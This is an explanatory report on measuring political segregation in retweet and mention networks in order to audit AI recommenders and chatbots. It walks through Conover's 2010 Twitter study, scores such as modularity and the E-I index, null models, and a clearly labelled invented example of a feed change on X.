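# Auditing AI recommenders and chatbots for political polarisation with retweet networks and shared links

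## What would it mean to find AI-driven polarisation in sharing data?

Sharing data are public records of how people pass on political material online: the posts they repost, the hashtags they add and the news articles they link to. Researchers use these records to measure how separate the political left and right are. The method grew from a study of blogs, *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election* (Adamic and Glance, 2005), which mapped the links among well over a thousand American political blogs and found that 91% stayed within the blogger's own political camp. *Political Polarization on Twitter* (Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2011) applied the idea to tweets from the autumn of 2010 and found that left and right rarely retweeted each other.

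An auditor would also like to use the same sharing data as evidence that an AI system, whether a feed's ranking software or a chatbot, has polarised its users. That is much harder to show, mainly because the data record so little of what happens between the system and its users.

### The systems and the traces

A recommender is the system that selects and orders the posts in a user's feed, the scrolling list at the centre of most social media apps. The EU's Digital Services Act defines the term more broadly. Article 3(s), reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, covers any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to users or to set its order and prominence, including in search results.

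The alternative to a recommender is a chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, offered both, under the tabs "For you" and "Following". *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared them and found that the recommender added posts from accounts the user did not follow, moved some posts up and hid others. The recommender was the default, and 76% of the study's participants already used it. X's newer recommender still mixes posts from followed accounts with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the code that X released in January 2026 ranks these posts with a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) adapted from Grok-1, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

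A chatbot is a program that replies to whatever a user types, nowadays with a language model. It differs from a feed in a way that matters a good deal for an audit, because a feed arranges posts that other people published, while a chatbot writes new text for one person in a conversation that nobody else sees unless the user shares some of it.

A retweet rebroadcasts a post to one's own followers. X now calls this a repost, and its *How to Repost* page describes the same act, with the option of adding a comment. A mention names another account in a post, either to address that person or to talk about them, and replies count as mentions. A hashtag is a word with a # in front of it that links to recent posts with the same tag. In 2010 American conservatives gathered under #tcot ("Top Conservatives on Twitter") and progressives under #p2, though anyone could use either tag and some people used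 both to reach the other side. A shared link is a web address in a post, and the relevant ones here lead to news sites.

Of these, the retweet has attracted the most attention because it often works as an endorsement, as Conover observes in the doctoral thesis *Digital Democracy* (2013). People who see an opponent's post will rarely retweet it but may well reply to it, often angrily, so mentions connect people who are separated in the retweet network.

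### From what a system offers to what a person thinks

Between an AI system and a change in someone's politics there are four steps:

1. The system offers the user certain posts or answers.
2. The user sees some of them.
3. The user shares some of what they have seen.
4. The user comes to think something different, or does not.

Sharing data record only the third.

The first step is hard to check even though X publishes its code, because the code of a system that learns its preferences from data does not reveal those preferences. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, makes this point in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Earlier releases showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas in the newer one a trained model controls the selection. Researchers therefore have to look at the feeds themselves. Gauthier and colleagues paid participants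 to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each feed setting. Only 784 of the roughly 6,000 people who completed the opening survey ran it at the start of the study. Even a saved feed is a slightly imperfect measure of exposure, meaning what a person actually saw, because people scroll past some posts.

The third step is evidence of the second only when an account retweets a post. The account's owner has then almost certainly seen the post, and Conover treats each retweet as implicit confirmation that the post reached the user's feed, though a user can also find a post through a search or a hashtag. If the account does not retweet a post, we can't tell whether the post never appeared or appeared ten times without interesting the user.

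Data on sharing cannot show the fourth step, which researchers usually observe by asking people. This step need not follow the third. A person can read something, change their mind and post nothing, which is probably what happens most of the time. The influence of chatbots is even harder to observe in sharing data, since a long conversation about immigration may leave no public trace, or at most a link that the user later posts without saying where it came from.

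### Three things that go by the name of polarisation

Segregation is the degree to which links in a network stay within partisan groups. It describes the network, not anyone's opinions. Ideological polarisation occurs when political groups' opinions move further apart. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, and surveys usually measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party.

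Polarisation and segregation are easy to mix up because the literature uses overlapping terms for them. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) uses "structural polarization" for what this report calls segregation, and other work prefers "interactional polarization". *netseg* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring polarisation and segregation in networks, notes that researchers sometimes conflate the two. "Echo chamber" is a separate term, and the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) says that echo chambers may emerge where divided opinion and a segregated network occur together.

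Segregation in a retweet network could rise without users changing their opinions or coming to dislike anyone. Suppose a feed begins to favour posts from a user's friends, and most people's friends vote as they do. Users will then retweet people who share their politics more often, but a survey of their attitudes taken before and after the change would find no difference.

Segregation and dislike can even move in opposite directions. In the computer simulation in *What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments* (2025), members of groups evenly balanced between left and right had more contact with opposing views, and affective polarisation grew faster in those groups. The proposed explanation is that opposing views can provoke people instead of opening their minds. Because a simulation follows rules its makers wrote, this is evidence that the combination is possible,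 but not that it is common. It is still a reason to investigate further before treating a fall in segregation as good news.

Opinions and feelings are more closely tied, at least in theory. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) places voters along a line from left to right, cuts the line at a point *x*\*, and defines affective polarisation as the average animosity across all voters. If opinion becomes more polarised around *x*\*, in the sense the paper defines, average animosity must rise. But other shifts in opinion can also raise animosity, so a rise in animosity doesn't prove that opinion has become more polarised around *x*\*.

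In practice the tie can be looser than the model implies. When Gauthier and colleagues moved people from X's chronological feed to its recommender for about seven weeks, the participants' views on policy and current events became more conservative, while affective polarisation did not detectably change. (A general drift to the right is not ideological polarisation either. For that the two camps would have to move apart, and a drift can carry both the same way.)

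How much polarisation an audit finds also depends on the platform. *Political Polarization on the Digital Sphere* (2020) followed a single political controversy in Israel for 16 months, through nearly a quarter of a million contributions on Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp. It measured who interacted with whom, what positions they took and what emotions they expressed. Twitter users kept to their own side, moved further apart in their positions and were openly hostile. Polarisation declined on WhatsApp, and Facebook was the least divided of the three. An auditor who had only the Twitter data would have judged the same controversy to be much more polarised.

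### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim that sharing data might support is that an audience has split, with left and right each sharing their own side's material and little of the other's. To establish this, a researcher needs the sharing network, a way to tell which side each account is on, and an estimate of how much separation would occur by chance.

We can learn almost nothing about AI from this alone. The bloggers whom Adamic and Glance studied chose their own links, many of them in standing lists of favourite blogs at the side of the page, and the two camps were already clear. Conover and colleagues found the same division on Twitter in posts from 2010, six years before the platform introduced its feed algorithm. We should therefore expect a strongly segregated retweet network on a political platform with or without a recommender, and finding one today is no evidence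 against the software ranking the posts.

A stronger claim is that the AI system caused some or all of the split. Showing this, known as attribution, requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system, which is hard to get from observation alone. If two people who retweet each other hold similar views, they may have grown alike through contact, or they may have sought each other out because they were already alike. Conover cites evidence that the two explanations cannot be distinguished using data of this kind, and gives this as the reason companies turned to experiments. During the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users which of their friends had voted and withheld this from about 600,000 others. Reported voting was slightly but significantly higher in the first group. The 600,000 were a holdout, a randomly chosen group kept off a system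 so that others can be compared with them.

The strongest claim is that the split then changed people's attitudes. Supporting it also requires a measure of opinion or feeling, and some reason to think that the separation caused the change rather than another property of the system. A recommender that promoted one party's posts to everybody might shift opinion considerably without making the two sides any less likely to retweet each other. So an auditor can't tell from segregation alone whether the system changed anyone's attitudes.

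### An example: cross-party retweets fall after a feed change

In July 2026 X adjusted its recommender to give more prominence to posts between mutuals, accounts that follow each other. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the algorithm had been missing information about mutuals, so friends appeared less often in a user's replies and the reply section felt like a battleground among strangers. Bier added that the change should "help clusters form around interests more easily" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*).

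The stated purpose had nothing to do with parties, but such a change might still separate left from right, because politics is an interest and people who follow each other probably agree more often than strangers do. Suppose an outside researcher counts retweets by accounts with a known party leaning and finds that 6% cross party lines in the month before the change and 3% in the month after. These figures, like the others below, are invented.

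Segregation has risen, but this does not show that hostility has risen too. If Bier was right about the battleground, hostility may have dropped. At least four explanations fit the rise in segregation.

The feed may have shown people different posts. Suppose that before the change partisan users saw 100,000 posts, 20,000 of them from the other party, and retweeted one in 50 posts from their own side and one in 200 from the other. That makes 1,600 retweets within parties and 100 across, or about 6% across. If the feed then cuts the other party's posts to 11,000 and fills the space with posts from users' own side, the same retweet rates produce 1,780 retweets within parties and 55 across, or 3% across.

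Different people may also have been active in the two months. For example, 12% of moderates' retweets might cross party lines, compared with 2% of committed partisans'. If moderates account for 40% of all retweets in the first month and 10% in the second, the overall cross-party share falls from 6% to 3%, even though no individual's share has changed. The feed change might have caused this if moderates found the new feed dull and drifted away, but the summer holidays might also have caused it.

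A change in the news could also have caused the fall in cross-party sharing. Supporters of both parties share flood warnings, but hardly anyone shares the other side's opinion of a contested court ruling. If a month of floods were followed by a month of court rulings, the change in the mix of stories would produce the same fall as a change in the mix of people, even if the recommender had no effect.

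Finally, the same users may have made different choices about the same posts. If the other party still supplies 20,000 of the 100,000 posts in the feed, but people retweet one in 400 of them instead of one in 200, there are 1,600 retweets within parties and 50 across, so 3% of retweets again cross party lines. These retweet counts look just like those from the case in which the feed withheld the posts, and only a record of what users were shown would separate the two. Even that record would not settle whether the recommender was to blame, because users may have become warier of the other side in response to events in the world or to what the feed had shown them in the weeks before.

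## How is partisan segregation in a retweet network measured?

Unlike the researcher in the example above, real researchers seldom know which party each account favours, because most users never state one and there are too many users to look up individually. Researchers usually group the accounts by their connections in the network instead. They first have to decide which posts are political. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) describes the common procedure as building a network, splitting it into two groups and calculating how separate the groups are. A careful researcher also reads some users' posts to check that the groups match the users' politics.

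Conover and colleagues' study of the 2010 midterms is a good example because it includes all of these steps. It started with a sample of about 355 million tweets from Twitter's public stream, sent between 14 September and 1 November 2010.

### Choosing the political posts

The study included fewer than one in a thousand of those tweets. To find them, Conover and colleagues started with the two most popular political hashtags, #p2 on the left and #tcot on the right, and looked for other tags that appeared in the same tweets. They scored each candidate with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of tweets containing both tags divided by the number containing at least one. If #p2 appeared in 1,000 tweets, another tag in 100 and both together in 10, the coefficient would be 10/1,090, or about 0.009. The cutoff was 0.005, so this tag would pass.

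Of the 66 hashtags that passed, the researchers removed 11 as too broad or ambiguous, including #economy, #israel and #news. They kept every tweet that contained at least one of the other 55, which left 252,300 tweets from about 45,000 users.

The exact cutoff made little difference, because a lower one brought in unrelated hashtags but only a few more political tweets. A more serious limitation, which Conover acknowledges in the thesis, is that the sample contains only people who use political hashtags. Someone who labels a tweet "Top Conservatives on Twitter" is probably more partisan than the average voter.

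Later studies selected posts more broadly. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 543 million retweets and quote tweets (retweets with a comment added) from a collection of tweets that mentioned the candidates in the 2020 US presidential election. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 43.7 million English posts by subject, and about 13% were classed as political. Sorting by subject picks up political posts without hashtags, but the result depends on which posts the model classes as political.

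They then built a separate network for each of ten topics, such as the war in Ukraine and the Trump administration. Keeping topics apart matters because, according to Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, mixing unrelated topics lowers the segregation score, however polarised each topic is by itself. Two people who never retweet each other on immigration may do so on football or the weather.

### Building the network

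In Conover and colleagues' retweet network, each account is a node, and a link runs from one account to another if the second retweeted the first, so links point the way the information travelled. About 24,000 accounts had at least one link. Of these, 18,470 belonged to a single connected component, a set of accounts in which a chain of links joins every pair. The next largest component had 102 accounts, so the researchers analysed only the largest one. Their well-known result therefore describes about 41% of the users in the sample.

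A second network, built from mentions, linked each account to the accounts it named in its tweets. Its largest component had 7,175 accounts.

One retweet was enough to create a link in this study. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, required at least two between a pair of accounts. They found that using only one gave unreliable results in their data, presumably because a single retweet is weak evidence of agreement. They also left out quote tweets, since the added comment can attack the original tweet. Li and colleagues kept them because quote tweets made up only 6.83% of their data and openly hostile ones a very small share.

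Garimella and colleagues also tried linking accounts that used the same hashtags or shared the same web addresses. The resulting groups overlapped heavily even on bitterly disputed topics, so the researchers went back to retweets and follower links.

### Splitting it in two

Conover and colleagues split each network using label propagation. Every account starts with one of two labels. Each account then takes whichever label most of its neighbours have, with ties broken at random, and this repeats until the labels stop changing. People who retweet one another tend to end up with the same label, although the method doesn't use what they wrote.

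The method is fast, but different starting labels or tie-breaks can lead to different groups. Conover and colleagues therefore took their starting labels from another splitting method and ran this one 100 times on each network. They compared the runs using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two runs produce identical groups and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The average was 0.96 for the retweet network and 0.89 for the mention network, so the groups were stable.

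Stability doesn't show that two is the right number of groups. A method set to find two groups will find two in almost any network, including a random one. Conover and colleagues tried larger numbers and found that the retweet groups were politically purest with two. In the mention network, increasing the number only produced smaller groups that were still politically mixed.

Two groups can be too few, even in American politics. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) analysed a retweet network of 14 million accounts from the 2020 election with the Louvain method, which does not require the number of groups to be set in advance. Besides the communities it studies further, the paper reports a mainstream-news cluster and two small far-right clusters. A two-way split would have had to put the mainstream-news accounts on one side. Similarly, when Garimella and colleagues split a network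 of retweets about gun control after the Sandy Hook school shooting into two groups, moderates ended up with gun-control supporters. An earlier study had separated the moderates from both gun-control supporters and gun-rights advocates.

### Checking the groups against people's politics

So far the groups are only sets of accounts that retweet each other. To find out whether they were political camps, one of Conover's team read the tweets of 1,000 random users who appeared in both networks and marked each user as left, right or undecidable. An outside judge did the same for 200 of them. Agreement between the two readers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.80 for the left and 0.82 for the right, but only 0.42 for the undecidable users. A second author then read the tweets of all 1,000 users, and a user received a political label if either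 author could determine one, which left only 8% unlabelled.

The labels matched the retweet groups well. Among labelled users in the smaller group (7,115 accounts), 93% were on the right and about 1% on the left. Among those in the larger group (11,355 accounts), 80% were on the left, 9% were on the right and 11% were undecidable. The splitting method used no information about anyone's politics, so this match is strong evidence that the main division in the network was partisan.

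In the mention network, by contrast, nearly all accounts (7,021) fell into one group that was 40% left and 52% right. The other group had 154 accounts, most of them on the right.

Hand-labelling is slow, and newer studies often replace it. Li and colleagues rated each user by the political leaning of the news sites in their retweets. This method is of little use for retweets without links, only 1.5% of which received a score. On Bluesky, Salloum and colleagues gave a language model up to ten posts that a user had written or reposted and had it classify the user as for, against or neutral on the topic. They checked its answers only in small samples. The model made most of its mistakes on sarcasm and very short posts, and it often classed people who posted plain headlines as neutral.

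Their results also show why the labels are needed. When they split the Bluesky network for posts about AI using only who reposted whom, they found two groups with a separation of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete. Yet the model classed at least 70% of the users in each group as neutral. The groups seldom reposted each other, but if the labels are roughly right, most people in both had not taken a side. Without the labels, an auditor could easily have mistaken this separation for a fierce dispute about AI.

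### Three ways to score the separation

The simplest of the common scores is the E-I index. *Krackhardt’s EI-index*, an online explainer, traces it to a 1988 paper by Krackhardt and Stern. If *E* is the number of external links, which run between groups, and *I* is the number of internal links, which stay inside them, then

E-I index = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

The index is −1 if every link stays inside a group and 1 if every link crosses between groups. It does not adjust for the number of links that would cross by chance.

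Modularity does. It compares the links inside groups with the number we would expect if accounts kept their number of links but connected at random. Zhang, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Structural Political Fragmentation*, give the formula as

*Q* = (1 / 2*m*) × Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ / 2*m*)

where the sum runs over all pairs of accounts in the same group. Here *m* is the number of links in the network, *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if accounts *i* and *j* have a link and 0 if not, and *k*ᵢ is the number of links that account *i* has. The term *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ / 2*m* is roughly how many links the two accounts would share by chance.

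With only two groups, the formula reduces to the share of links that would cross between groups by chance minus the share that actually does.

Here are two invented networks, each with 100 links, of which 10 cross between the groups.

| | Even network | Lopsided network |
|---|---|---|
| Links inside group A | 45 | 80 |
| Links inside group B | 45 | 10 |
| Links between the groups | 10 | 10 |
| Link ends in group A and group B | 100 and 100 | 170 and 30 |
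| Links expected to cross by chance | 50 | 25.5 |
| E-I index | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Modularity | 0.40 | 0.155 |

In both networks 90 links are internal and 10 are external, so the E-I index is (10 − 90)/100 = −0.80. With two groups, modularity is the share of links expected to cross between them if the 200 link ends were paired at random, minus the actual share of 0.10. In the even network each group has half the ends, so the expected share is 0.50 and modularity is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. In the lopsided network group A has 85% of the ends and group B has 15%, so the expected share is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255 and modularity is 0.255 − 0.10 = 0.155.

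Both scores are correct. The E-I index shows that nine in ten links stay inside a group in both networks. But in the lopsided network, half of the 20 links that involve group B connect it to group A, so group B is hardly isolated, and only modularity reflects this. Modularity has the disadvantage that it can change when the sizes of the groups change. If many conservatives left a platform, the modularity of its retweet network might fall even if the remaining users were no more willing to retweet the other side than before.

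A variant, the adaptive E-I index, tries to correct for group size by using the density of links (the share of possible links that exist) rather than their number. Salloum and colleagues used this index to get the 0.94 for AI on Bluesky, reversing the sign so that a higher score means more separation. When they grouped users by stance instead, the network for the war in Ukraine scored 0.90, although only about 1% of its users supported Russia. A high score therefore means that the two sides seldom repost each other, but nearly all users may still be on the same side.

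Conover and colleagues measured segregation using modularity, which was 0.48 for retweets and 0.17 for mentions. The retweet score is close to 0.5, the maximum that Zhang and colleagues' formulas imply for a network of two equal groups, where half of the links would stay inside a group by chance. With three equal groups the maximum is 0.67, so a score of 0.48 would indicate much weaker segregation relative to the maximum.

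The two networks differ in size and density, so Conover and colleagues compared each network's modularity with that of shuffled copies instead of comparing 0.48 with 0.17 directly. They made 1,000 copies of each network, shuffling the links but keeping the number each account had, and split each copy in two by the same method. The retweet network's modularity was 11.02 standard deviations above the average for its copies (its z-score), while the mention network's was only 2.06 above.

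The paper uses Chebyshev's inequality, a very cautious rule that works for a distribution of any shape, because its appendix shows that the shuffled scores don't follow a bell curve. By this rule, the chance of a shuffled network scoring as high as the real one is at most 0.8% for retweets and at most 24% for mentions. If the scores did follow a bell curve, the chance of a z-score of at least 2.06, the value for mentions, would be about 2%. The division among retweeters is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the weaker one among mentions could be.

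The random walk controversy score, which Garimella and colleagues introduced, measures something closer to the spread of information. It starts with the most-linked accounts on each side, which stand for the influential people there. Toss a coin to choose a side, begin at a random account on that side, and keep following links at random until you reach one of the influential accounts on either side. After many such walks, calculate

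RWC = *P*(X|X) × *P*(Y|Y) − *P*(Y|X) × *P*(X|Y)

where *P*(Y|X) is the probability that a walk that ended on side X had started on side Y. Suppose 1,000 walks start on each side, and 900 of each thousand end on the side where they began. The score is then 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.80. It is near 1 if walks almost never change sides, and near 0 if they change sides about as often as they stay.

Garimella and colleagues tested the score on ten hashtags that they considered controversial and ten that they did not, such as #mothersday. It separated the two sets better than the other measures they tried. Conover's retweet network scored 0.77, while Adamic and Glance's network of political blogs, often cited as a standard example of division, scored only 0.42.

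Garimella and colleagues also calculated daily controversy scores for retweets about Venezuelan politics in early 2013. The score dropped on the day President Hugo Chávez died, when people inside and outside the country were retweeting the same news, and rose again as the parties began fighting over the election to replace him. Venezuelans probably did not settle their political differences that day, so the drop looks like a real case of the news effect in the invented example of X's feed.

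Anyone comparing published scores should also check their formulas. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä reverse Garimella's random walk probabilities, using the chance of ending on a side given where the walk started. The two versions give the same score if both sides keep the same share of their walks. If one side keeps 95% and the other 65%, Garimella's version gives 0.66 and theirs gives 0.60. They also define the E-I index as external links divided by internal ones, which would turn the −0.80 in the table into 0.11. Published code would clear up such differences, but fewer than 2% of roughly 8,000 works on networks and polarisation link to any, according to *netseg*.

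### Why mentions looked so different

Conover and colleagues also counted links between the users they had labelled by hand. They divided each count by the number expected if every link kept its starting point but led to a random labelled user. A ratio of 1 means politics made no difference to the number of links.

| Direction of link | Retweets | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 1.70 | 1.23 |
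| Left to right | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Right to left | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Right to right | 2.32 | 1.31 |

Retweet links run from the author to the person who retweets, so the 0.05 means conservatives retweeted left-wing authors one-twentieth as often as they would have if they had ignored politics. The ratio was 0.03 for left-wing users retweeting conservatives. Users also favoured their own side in mentions, but far less.

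The ratios imply that about 58% of the labelled users were on the left, and therefore that only about 2% of retweets crossed the divide in either direction. By contrast, they imply that about 29% of the left's mentions named someone on the right, and about 44% of the right's mentions named someone on the left.

Conover and colleagues propose that hashtags exposed people to opponents' tweets, which they tended to answer rather than retweet. Nearly 30% of the tweets in a search for the progressive hashtag #p2 came from the right. Some progressives were annoyed enough to start a new tag, #p21, to avoid them.

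Some evidence supports this explanation. Users who mixed left-wing and right-wing hashtags sent and received more mentions across the divide than users who stuck to one side's hashtags. However, this is only a correlation. People who enjoy arguing with opponents may use the opponents' hashtags and also reply to them more, so the hashtags may not have caused the replies.

Conover and colleagues describe many of the messages in their data as disparaging the other side, so the mentions were not a sign of harmony either. They also cite earlier work suggesting that such encounters can harden people's loyalties. The choice of network therefore matters a great deal to an auditor. If a recommender started showing people more posts from their opponents, they might send many angry replies but hardly any new retweets. The mention network would then become less segregated, while the retweet network would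 barely change.

### What a retweet is evidence of

All of these scores treat a link as a sign of agreement, which is usually reasonable for retweets. In *Do Retweets indicate Interest, Trust, Agreement?*, Metaxas, Mustafaraj and colleagues (2014) surveyed 316 people about why they retweet. Among those who were not journalists, 75% said it was important to agree with the message, and 4% said it was not. Metaxas and colleagues also concluded that hashtags, particularly political ones, strengthen the signal of agreement, which supports that assumption in studies like Conover's. But Metaxas and colleagues recruited respondents through their own social and professional contacts, so the sample was highly educated, and people may not describe their motives accurately.

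Journalists were less likely to retweet out of agreement. Only 57% said agreement was important, and 18% said it was not. The survey included just 33 journalists and bloggers, but other evidence also suggests that the profession is different. Metaxas and colleagues found 2,585 Twitter profiles with a statement about whether retweets mean endorsement or agreement. Nearly all the statements were denials, and about half of the profiles they sampled belonged to people in the media. A journalist covering an election may retweet both parties as part of the job, which creates links between left and right that don't reflect shared opinions.

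Hostile retweets are a more awkward exception. *Antagonism also Flows through Retweets* (Calais Guerra, Souza and colleagues, 2017) studied Brazilian tweets about politics and football from 2010 to 2016. Football was useful because it has many groups of fans and well-known rivalries. When Cruzeiro fans retweeted fans of other clubs, about 65% of those retweets were of fans of Atlético, their main local rival. If they had retweeted fans of the 11 other clubs in the study equally, Atlético's share would have been 9%. In general, fans retweeted fans of rival clubs more than they retweeted fans of other clubs that weren't rivals.

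The explanation was partly mockery. Users found old posts by their opponents, sometimes six years old, and retweeted them without comment when events had made them look foolish. Excluding quote tweets does not remove these posts, because they were shared as ordinary retweets. A study with only two groups cannot detect the pattern either, because it has no neutral third group to compare the rivals with.

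Mockery of this kind makes hostile groups look closer than they are. It also comes in bursts after major events, so segregation could appear to fall just as hostility was rising. Researchers could partly correct for this by dropping retweets made years after the original post, or counting them separately. Half of the retweets in the political data came within about 15 minutes of the original post, so such late ones are suspect.

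Hostile retweets probably matter little when describing how divided a network is. If half of the 2% of retweets that crossed the divide in 2010 had been mockery, the network would still have been strongly segregated. Hostile retweets matter much more when measuring change. In the invented example of X's feed, the whole finding was a fall in cross-party retweets from 6% to 3%, and cross-party retweets are the least likely to mean agreement.

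## When does a segregation score mean more than chance, and can two scores be compared?

An audit needs at least two segregation scores to compare, such as scores from before and after a recommender changed, or from two platforms. The difference between them is evidence about partisan behaviour only if nothing else has affected either score. Scores can also change because of chance, automated accounts, the amount of activity, the mix of topics or changes in who uses the platform.

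### Random networks that look divided

Conover and colleagues compared their retweet network with shuffled copies, called null models, to check whether its segregation could be due to chance. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä tested how much this comparison matters, using eight common scores and 203 Twitter networks. Most came from the 2019 Finnish parliamentary election, and 20 came from Garimella and colleagues. On average, the networks had about 4,000 accounts and three links per account.

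All eight scores gave high values to random networks with no built-in groups. Five of them were modularity, the E-I index, the random walk controversy score and adaptive versions of the last two. The other three use the links that hold the two sides together, the position of popular accounts relative to the border, and the distance between the two sides' opinions in a simple model of influence.

The splitting step is the reason. If 4,000 accounts had about three links each, assigned at random, and we divided the accounts in half by tossing coins, about half of the links would cross the divide. But a splitting algorithm searches a huge number of divisions for one that few links cross. In a sparse network it can always find one, partly because many accounts have only one link, and it can put each of them on its neighbour's side.

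Salloum, Chen and Kivelä shuffled each real network in three ways, keeping more of its structure each time, and divided each shuffled copy into groups again. For modularity, both versions of the E-I index and the border score, copies that kept only the numbers of accounts and links reproduced much of the real network's score. For the other four scores, copies usually came close to the real value once they also kept each account's number of links. Real networks with fewer than four links per account still had an average random walk score of about 0.45 after this second kind of shuffling.

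Their network of tweets about a 2015 British election debate, tagged #leadersdebate, had a random walk score of 0.57, while its shuffled copies averaged 0.27. Their #translaw network, from the Finnish election, scored 0.68, but its shuffled copies averaged 0.74. An auditor comparing only the raw scores would conclude that #translaw was more divided, even though its score was no higher than chance would give.

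### What moves a score

All eight scores depend on the average number of links per account. In random networks they approach zero only when there are enough links, and one of them needs about ten per account, far more than most Twitter networks have. A platform may therefore seem more segregated when it loses activity or when a researcher collects a smaller sample, since both reduce the number of links per account.

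The random walk score also falls as a network grows, because it uses a fixed number of influential accounts regardless of the number of users. This could mislead someone auditing a feed, as an example from Salloum, Chen and Kivelä shows. An earlier experiment found that showing people opposing views on Twitter could increase their political polarisation. If the researchers had used the random walk score instead of a survey, the extra activity that the experiment probably caused could have lowered the score and led them to the opposite conclusion.

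Four of the eight scores, including both random walk versions, rise when a few accounts hold a large share of the links. For example, if thousands of people retweet one celebrity, a random walk that starts near the celebrity will probably end there, whether or not the network has two camps. This likely explains the high scores of the shuffled #translaw networks.

The relative size of the groups has the least effect on the E-I index and its adaptive version, which changed by only a few percentage points in simulations where the smaller group made up 10% to 50% of the network. Modularity is much more sensitive to group size, as the lopsided network in the previous section showed. Scoring one party separately is even harder. In *Whose Polarization Is It?*, Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026) compared minorities with majorities that differed only in size and position, and found that the measures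 systematically rated the minorities as more polarised. None of the measures they tested passed every check that applied to it.

Mixing topics can halve a modularity score even when nobody has become more willing to retweet an opponent. Suppose people divide perfectly into left and right on immigration, and just as perfectly into supporters and opponents of a new airport, but the two divisions are unrelated. With equal groups, each topic has a modularity of 0.50. If we combine the two networks, with equal numbers of links from each, and split users into left and right, all of the immigration links stay inside a group but only half of the airport links do. A quarter of all links now cross between groups, so modularity is 0.25.

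Something similar may have happened in Spain, where *Far-right party influence on polarization dynamics in electoral campaign* (Rifà, Massachs and colleagues, 2024) found lower average segregation on Twitter around Barcelona's 2019 city election than around Andalusia's 2022 regional election. Andalusian users formed a left bloc and a right bloc, while in Barcelona Catalan independence cut across left and right. An auditor comparing two months on one platform could see the same kind of difference if a second issue entered the news.

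### Subtracting chance

The remedy that Salloum, Chen and Kivelä propose is to shuffle each network many times, keeping each account's number of links, and calculate

normalised score = observed score − average score of the shuffled copies

Each network has 500 shuffled copies. Subtracting the mean shuffled score from the observed score gives 0.57 − 0.27 = 0.30 for #leadersdebate and 0.68 − 0.74 = −0.06 for #translaw, which reverses their order. A second version also divides by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores, which gives a z-score like Conover's.

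To test whether normalising helps, the researchers needed to know which networks were polarised, independently of the scores. The 20 networks from Garimella and colleagues already had labels. The researchers labelled the other 183 by reading samples of the tweets and looking for signs such as an "us versus them" mentality or attacks on opponents from both sides. About 47% of all the networks were labelled polarised. The researchers then measured how well each score separated these from the rest, using a Gini coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

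The raw scores' performance ranged from only 0.20 to 0.53. Normalising improved each of the eight scores by 38% to 220%, after which even the worst did better than the best raw score. The choice of score mattered much less than whether the researchers had normalised it. The E-I index, one of the simplest, was among the best.

This is good evidence for normalising, but the test was about telling polarised networks from others. An auditor usually has the harder problem of telling whether one polarised network has become slightly more polarised. A normalised score also has no obvious scale, so Salloum, Chen and Kivelä suggest reporting the raw score alongside the shuffled average when readers need to interpret the size of the number.

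Normalising doesn't always remove the influence of activity either. Rifà and colleagues calculated a z-score for modularity on each day of two election periods. In Andalusia, the z-score had a correlation of 0.92 with the average number of links and 0.76 with the number of users. In Barcelona, both correlations were about 0.44. Some of this may be real, since a campaign can draw people in and divide them at the same time. But a z-score tends to rise with the size of the network even if the division stays the same. If modularity is 0.40 and the shuffled copies average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the z-score is 7.5. In a larger network with the same modularity and the same shuffled average, but a standard deviation of 0.01, it is 15. A z-score measures how sure we can be that a division isn't due to chance, so comparing z-scores from networks of different sizes doesn't show which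 division is deeper.

Researchers also disagree about which features the shuffled copies should keep. Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, object that different choices give conflicting baselines, and that it is unclear whether to divide each copy into new groups or keep the original ones. They traced part of the random walk score's bias to walks that start at an influential account and so are already at their destination. Their own score treats every account as a possible source of information, and its expected value is zero when links and group labels are both random.

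That guarantee holds only if the labels are independent of the links, and they are not when an algorithm has derived the groups from those same links. Auditors could take the labels from another source, such as hand-labelling, or use a splitting method that can leave the network as one group, as Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2024) did in *Anatomy of Elite and Mass Polarization in Social Networks*. Their method accepts two groups only if they allow a shorter description of the network than one group does, so a random network should get a score of zero.

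### When the users change

Shuffling does not correct for a change in who uses the platform. Take the even network from the previous section, which had 90 links inside the two groups, 10 between them and an E-I index of −0.80. Suppose five of the cross-party links were made by users who had no other links, and those users leave the platform. The index becomes (5 − 90)/95 = −0.89, and modularity rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Segregation has risen, although none of the remaining users has changed their behaviour.

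An auditor can remove this effect by counting only links between accounts that were active in both periods. In the example, the remaining users score −0.89 both before and after. But the recommender may have driven the other users away, and excluding them would then hide part of its effect. People who stay for years may also be unusual. *Dynamics of Ideological Biases of Social Media Users* reports that 49.7% of the Twitter users in its data (2023) dropped out between September and December, so even a short study can lose about half of its users.

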